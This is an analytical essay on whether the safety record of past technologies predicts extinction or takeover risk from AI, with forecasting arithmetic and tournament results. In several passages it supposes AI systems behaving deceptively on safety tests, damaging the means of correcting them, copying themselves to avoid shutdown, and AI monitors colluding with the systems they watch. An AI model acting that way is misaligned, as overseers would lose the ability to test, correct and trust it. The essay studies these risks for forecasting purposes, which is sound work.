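Whether a technology has goals also matters to how people make it safe. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight. Engineers put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and pressurised it repeatedly until the cabin failed from metal fatigue. They learned from this how to build stronger cabins, and later jets were much safer. The test worked because metal, which has no goals, cracks in a tank for the same reasons it cracks in flight.

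Carlsmith points out that planes and rockets never try to seem safer than they are. An AI system with problematic goals might, if passing a test would give it more freedom to pursue them. Asteroids are like planes in this respect. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit, which was difficult even though the asteroid could not move to avoid the spacecraft.

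Defences that work very well against accidents can be nearly useless against a capable agent. Suppose a system has 100 routes to failure and engineers have blocked 99 of them. If a random fault is equally likely to take any route, the defences stop it 99% of the time, but an opponent that can work out which route is still open gets through every time. The planners of France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts built before the Second World War, left gaps where they thought an attack would be slow, and in 1940 the German army came through one of them.

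Some hazards adapt without having goals. Bacteria, for example, evolve resistance to antibiotics. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves while it lasted. When Ofria varied the test to disguise it, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some still passed.

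Adaptation is therefore the main problem, and goals are one source of it. Evolution produces a way past a defence only after many failed attempts. An agent that understands the defence can plan a way past it in advance, so people have fewer failed attempts to learn from.

Ordinary products have also cheated on safety tests, but only because people designed them to. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. American researchers exposed the problem after measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, which the software wasn't programmed to treat as a test. It is encouraging that an unexpected test worked, but a capable AI system might recognise a new kind of test without being programmed to.

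Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argues that people will have only one real chance with superintelligence, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody able to try again. One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which its engineers had designed to receive new software by radio so that they could fix mistakes. In 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, and they never regained contact. Viking had no goals, so a technology can become impossible to repair without them. But a system that wanted to keep its goals would have a reason to deliberately damage the means of correcting it.

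Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AI. But he doubts the lessons will hold for systems powerful enough to kill everyone, just as lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion. Some commenters on the essay replied that the important question is how much of what people learn from earlier systems will carry over, and that his examples don't answer it.

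In the loan example, the strength of the evidence depends on how often thieves return the money. Suppose honest people always return the ten dollars. If half of all thieves keep it, an honest person is twice as likely as a thief to return it, so returning it is some evidence of honesty. If nine thieves in ten return it because they are waiting for a bigger chance, an honest person is only about 1.1 times as likely to return it, so the evidence is much weaker. Passing a test could likewise become weaker evidence that an AI system is safe as systems get better at recognising tests. A failed test would still be informative, which is a good reason to keep testing.

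### Breeding, markets and laws

People have long experience making goal-directed animals easier to live with. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing the tamest in each generation. Within a few decades, many of the foxes wagged their tails and sought human company. AI developers also select for good behaviour in training, and they have much more control than Belyaev had.

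Markets could push in the same direction. Carlsmith notes that nobody would buy a cleaning robot that killed people's cats, and that the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly. A company whose AI seized its customers' computers would soon lose its customers.

But selection can produce drives that only roughly match what the breeder wanted. Farmers bred border collies to herd sheep, and some of the dogs also try to herd children and bicycles. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* gives the example of humans. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it gave them separate desires for food, sex and friendship. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* describes hypothetical aliens who watch early humans and conclude that they want as many descendants as possible, which the invention of birth control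 would later disprove.

This is a good reason to doubt that training always gives AI the intended goals, though it doesn't show how far off the actual goals will be. Developers can examine a model and retrain it, whereas evolution had no mechanism for inspecting human brains or correcting human desires. The foxes are an imperfect precedent too, because no fox could understand what Belyaev was selecting for and pretend to be tame, as an AI might.

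Carlsmith worries more about AI systems that behave well enough to sell than about those that misbehave openly. Customers can't reject a system over a fault they haven't seen, and they will pay more for an agent that doesn't give up easily.

Human institutions also restrain agents whose goals differ from everyone else's. In Carlsmith's example, a company hires a contractor named Bob, who wants money for himself. The company pays him for his work, keeps him out of its bank account and relies on the law to discourage theft, so nobody needs to make him care about the company. In a later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith hopes that people can shape AI systems' motives and limit their options well enough to use those systems to make the next generation safer.

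The arrangement with Bob works because he isn't much better at hacking than the company is at security. Institutions also have an advantage over human agents because ambitious people need other people's help. When senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in August 1991, some of their troops refused to attack the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. An AI system that could copy itself and run its own operations would need fewer willing helpers. It would still need chips and electricity, which people supply, so some of this protection remains.

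People could use AI systems to guard against other AI systems. The AI Futures Project observes that defenders in ordinary computer security assume that some of their tools won't work against them. They don't worry, for example, that a spam filter is colluding with spammers. Companies that use AI to monitor AI will have to check that assumption.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Whether the history of technology is a good guide to AI depends on how a catastrophe would happen. *The technology bucket error*, a 2023 forum post, rejects "all tech" as a reference class and suggests that AI could just as accurately be called a "weapon" or an "alien mind". Each label suits a different danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise treats AI takeover, highly destructive technologies and the concentration of power as separate challenges. For comparison with past technologies, three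 routes are useful:

| Route | What happens | Closest cases in the record | Does the objection block transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and war | People use AI to kill or subjugate other people | The world wars, colonial conquest | Mostly not |
| Accident and pollution | AI does harm that nobody intended, and does not resist correction | Dam failures, leaded petrol, CFCs | Mostly not |
| Takeover by AI | AI systems gain power and keep it against people's efforts | None | Yes |

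When people misuse AI or use it in war, the dangerous goals are theirs, as they were when armies used railways and explosives. The record of past technologies therefore applies to these risks, but it includes two wars that each killed more than 1% of humanity. The record may still understate the risk from AI, because a person with capable AI agents would need fewer human accomplices who might refuse to help.

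The record also applies to accidents and pollution. If a faulty update makes a hospital's software give wrong doses, the software won't try to stop engineers from fixing it. Past technologies have still done a great deal of harm through accidents and pollution, some of it for decades before anyone stopped it. On both of these routes, history gives some reassurance about extinction but very little about large-scale harm.

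Takeover has no close precedent among the 24 technologies, so forecasters have to look at other kinds of cases. Freitas-Groff considered governments and companies, which can be far more capable than any individual. Depending on how he measured it, they controlled between 5% and 50% of resources. He also estimated what share of other species the arrival of newly intelligent species had driven extinct. His figures ranged from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of about 7%. Both ranges are very wide, but they come from cases that involve things with goals. Freitas-Groff thought AGI would probably do more damage than accidental threats because it would be an agent.

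Some catastrophes would combine misuse and takeover. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone seeking profit, or wanting machines to replace humanity, might deliberately release an AI system designed to preserve itself. This would start as misuse, but arresting the person responsible wouldn't stop the system. A forecaster should therefore count it as a takeover, and past wars would be a poor guide to how it would end.

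Even if the objection succeeds, it only removes a reason for reassurance and doesn't show that a takeover is likely. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book for offering too little evidence for the claim in its title. A Lawfare review of the book identifies three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI could actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Neither the safety of electricity nor its lack of goals answers any of these questions.

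## How far the record of past technologies should move an estimate for AI

A forecaster can start from the record of past technologies even though AI takeover may have no close precedent. Kahneman's method is to take the estimate for the reference class, then raise or lower it for whatever is distinctive about the new case. Narayanan and Kapoor would not use this method here, since they deny that extinction from AI has a usable reference class. For forecasters who accept one, the difficulty is deciding how large the adjustments should be.

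### Adjusting in odds

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. The estimate for extinction from the 24 general-purpose technologies, using the Jeffreys prior, was 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. To account for new evidence, the forecaster multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if AI will cause extinction than if it won't.

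With a ratio of 10, the odds become 10 to 49, or a probability of 17%. With a ratio of 0.1, they become 1 to 490, or 0.2%. Both ratios are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real one.

An insurer can measure how much a customer's traits should change its estimate of his risk. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, being nineteen and driving a sports car raises a new customer's estimated chance of a crash from 5% to 12%. That multiplies the odds by about 2.6, which means that such drivers are 2.6 times as common among people who crash as among people who don't. Nobody can measure the same ratio for technologies that have goals, because no technology has wiped out humanity. The ratio for AI has to come from arguments, experiments or other reference classes.

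Suppose a developer found that its best model had copied itself to outside computers, hidden the copies, and done so again after retraining meant to stop it. If this would happen by 2030 in half of the worlds heading for extinction by AI, but in only one in twenty of the others, the likelihood ratio would be 10. Evidence with a ratio of 0.1 might come from researchers who planted hidden goals in test models, showed that their methods found nearly all of them, and then found none in several generations of the most capable models. The ratio would be that low only if this result were ten times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one. If dangerous models could learn to evade the methods, it would be much closer to 1.

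A likelihood ratio of ten is large. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their sceptical and concerned participants for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds about AI. To illustrate the more informative cruxes, they describe a sceptic who starts at 1% and would move to 3.4% if the answer were yes and 0.4% if it were no. Those moves correspond to ratios of about 3.5 and 0.4. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt raised his estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 15% to allow for AI, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3.4.

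### Counting the same thing twice

The insurer could narrow the class to young drivers of fast cars, or it could start from all drivers and multiply the odds by 2.6. Either method gives 12%. If the insurer did both, it would get 26% and overcharge the customer.

Forecasters can easily count the same consideration twice, first in choosing a starting estimate for AI and then in adjusting it. A forecaster might decide that AI's goals make electricity a poor comparison and switch to newly intelligent species, for which Freitas-Groff found a weighted average extinction rate of about 7% among other species. If the forecaster then multiplied the odds by 10 because AI has goals, the estimate would rise to 43%. Most of that increase would be unjustified, because goals were already the reason for choosing that class. Sceptics can make the same mistake in the other direction by starting from a very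 low prior because it is hard to kill everyone, then lowering the estimate again because some people live in remote places.

Features that tend to occur together cause a subtler version of the problem. Suppose goals, autonomy and resistance to shutdown each seem to justify a ratio of 3. Multiplying the ratios gives 27, which raises an estimate of 2% to 36%. That would be right only if each feature added new information, but a system that resists shutdown almost certainly has goals and some autonomy already.

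Another error is to treat a weak prior as if it were strong evidence. The 2% comes from 24 cases, many of them things like bronze and the water wheel, and from a prior that other statisticians would replace. The choice of prior still matters after the adjustment:

| Starting estimate | After a ratio of 0.1 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% (the sceptic's prior, with a mean of 1%) | 0.004% | 0.4% |
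| 2% (Jeffreys) | 0.2% | 17% |
| 3.8% (Laplace) | 0.4% | 29% |

The odds of 1 to 49 already include ten thousand years of safe technology, so using those years again to dismiss an alarming test result would count them twice. The 2% is also more sensitive to new evidence than an insurer's 2% would be. Suppose both figures referred to a harm people could survive and record. If an insurer had seen 20 accidents among 1,000 drivers, one more would raise its estimate only to about 2.1%, whereas one catastrophe in a 25th technology would raise the Jeffreys estimate from 2% to 5.8%.

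### A separate estimate for each route

A single ratio for AI also obscures the differences between three routes to catastrophe: misuse and war, accidents and pollution, and takeover. The record of past technologies is much more informative about the first two than the third, so its effect on a forecaster's total risk estimate depends on how much of that risk they already attribute to takeover.

Suppose two forecasters both start with a 1% chance of extinction or disempowerment through misuse and war, and 0.5% through accidents. One puts takeover at 0.1% and the other at 5%. They then study the record of past technologies, and each halves the first two figures but leaves takeover alone. If the routes are independent, the totals change as follows:

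| Chance of takeover | Total before the record | Total after the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 5.7% |

Even if the two forecasters agree on every historical fact and on how to use it, the first has good reason to find the history of technology reassuring and the second to find it nearly irrelevant.

History can inform some parts of even a takeover estimate. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate multiplies several probabilities, which Rose Hadshar lists in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that AI systems able to plan and act strategically would be feasible by 2070, and an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to deploy them. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive, and a 65% chance that some deployed systems would seek power in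 ways that did more than about $1 trillion of damage. The product of these is about 14%. His overall estimate is 5%, which implies that a bit more than a third of such cases would end in existential catastrophe.

Leaded petrol is relevant to the incentives, since companies sold a profitable product for decades after doctors had warned about it. The ozone treaty is relevant to the last step, from serious damage to catastrophe, because it shows people responding to a danger in time. But engineers never had to stop earlier technologies, such as the steam engine, from seeking power, so the record is almost no help with the 40% estimate.

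### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best-known attempt to forecast these risks carefully. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), it brought together experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, who had proved accurate on near-term questions. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, disease and other sources. They worked alone, then in teams, where they could earn prizes for good written explanations.

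The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the most accurate forecasters, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions. Forecasters also predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' answers, and scored better the closer they came. This rewards careful thought about other people's reasoning, but a group that shares a mistake can still score well.

Hadshar gives these median forecasts for AI:

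| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A forecaster starting from 2% would have to multiply the odds by about 0.2 to reach the superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2100, and by about 1.5 to reach the experts' figure. The comparison is loose because the 2% isn't tied to a date. Still, the experts, the more worried group, were fairly close to the estimate from the list of technologies.

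The teams wrote joint explanations, so the arguments can't be neatly divided between superforecasters and experts. People with low forecasts mostly stressed how hard it would be to kill almost everyone. One team called extinction very unlikely "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". Others pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down isolated tribes than to exterminate every raccoon. They also noted that earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed. These are good reasons to doubt extinction, but most don't apply to disempowerment.

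People with high forecasts answered that AI could improve itself quickly, invent weapons nobody had thought of, and try to stop people from shutting it down. They expected companies and governments to hand over critical systems to AI for the sake of efficiency. Several of these arguments rest on differences between AI and the technologies in the class, so they are arguments for a high likelihood ratio.

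The superforecasters thought AI about half as likely as nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but about five times as likely to cause extinction. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction from AI. Their skill at this could be a sign of better judgment, but the superforecasters are a small community that has discussed forecasts at length, which would also help them guess one another's answers.

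### Why the two camps stayed apart

In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues investigated why the groups disagreed. Differences over when powerful AI would arrive explained surprisingly little. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

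One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would take a demonstration seriously, while the concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. Even so, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

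To move from the sceptics' final median of 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200. That is equivalent to more than four independent results, each with a ratio of 3.5 in the same direction.

Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued about whether the base rate gives sceptics an unfair advantage. One suggested that sceptics can just point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone predicting a break with the past needs a chain of theoretical steps to explain it. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for needing one. I think the reply is right about the starting point, and that a long argument should get a ratio close to 1 until some of its steps have been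 tested. A successful test of one step should then raise the ratio.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In spring 2026 it asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of matching electricity, the "technology of the century", a 24% chance of matching agriculture and an 11% chance of matching the rise of humans. They therefore thought AI was as likely to surpass electricity as to match it. Both experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates since the previous summer, the superforecasters by more.

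A scale of impact doesn't measure danger, but these answers matter when choosing a reference class. Someone this unsure whether AI belongs with electricity shouldn't rely on a single starting estimate taken from technologies like electricity.

The next survey, in May and June, asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The odds of catastrophe are about 5.4 times as high in the rapid scenario. This ratio may be the closest thing to an expert estimate of how much AI's distinctive abilities matter, although AI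 in the slow scenario is not the same as an ordinary general-purpose technology.

The panel was much less divided about smaller disasters. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. Panelists most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Past technologies have caused many accidents on this scale, so the record supports a high forecast here.

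In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts made by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median forecast from four leading models for an AI catastrophe of the same size was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. LEAP's experts had given 2% and 5% without assuming any particular rate of progress. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The project has separate questions on disempowerment, misalignment, biological risks and cyberattacks, which makes it easier to see which of these drives a forecast.

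A model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July, several months earlier than its trend line had suggested. But Alexander points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that nobody yet knows how quickly this accuracy declines on less traditional questions. The models also learned from human writing, including earlier arguments about AI risk, so their forecasts don't independently confirm anyone's view.

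### How earlier forecasts of AI progress fared

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology.

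Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual was no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change. That counts in favour of base rates, since most things on the list stayed the same or kept to their trend, although AI did not.

Newer forecasts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help solve, one of these prize problems by 2040. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd himself forecast that AI would score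 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI had already reached 94% by September.

In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The same people had given 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. If AGI now looks more likely to arrive by 2070, then by their own reasoning their overall estimate should probably move towards 1%.

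The institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. The more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so the results don't show that the experts were right about the danger. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. So far, history has been a much better guide to the slow pace of economic change than to AI capabilities.
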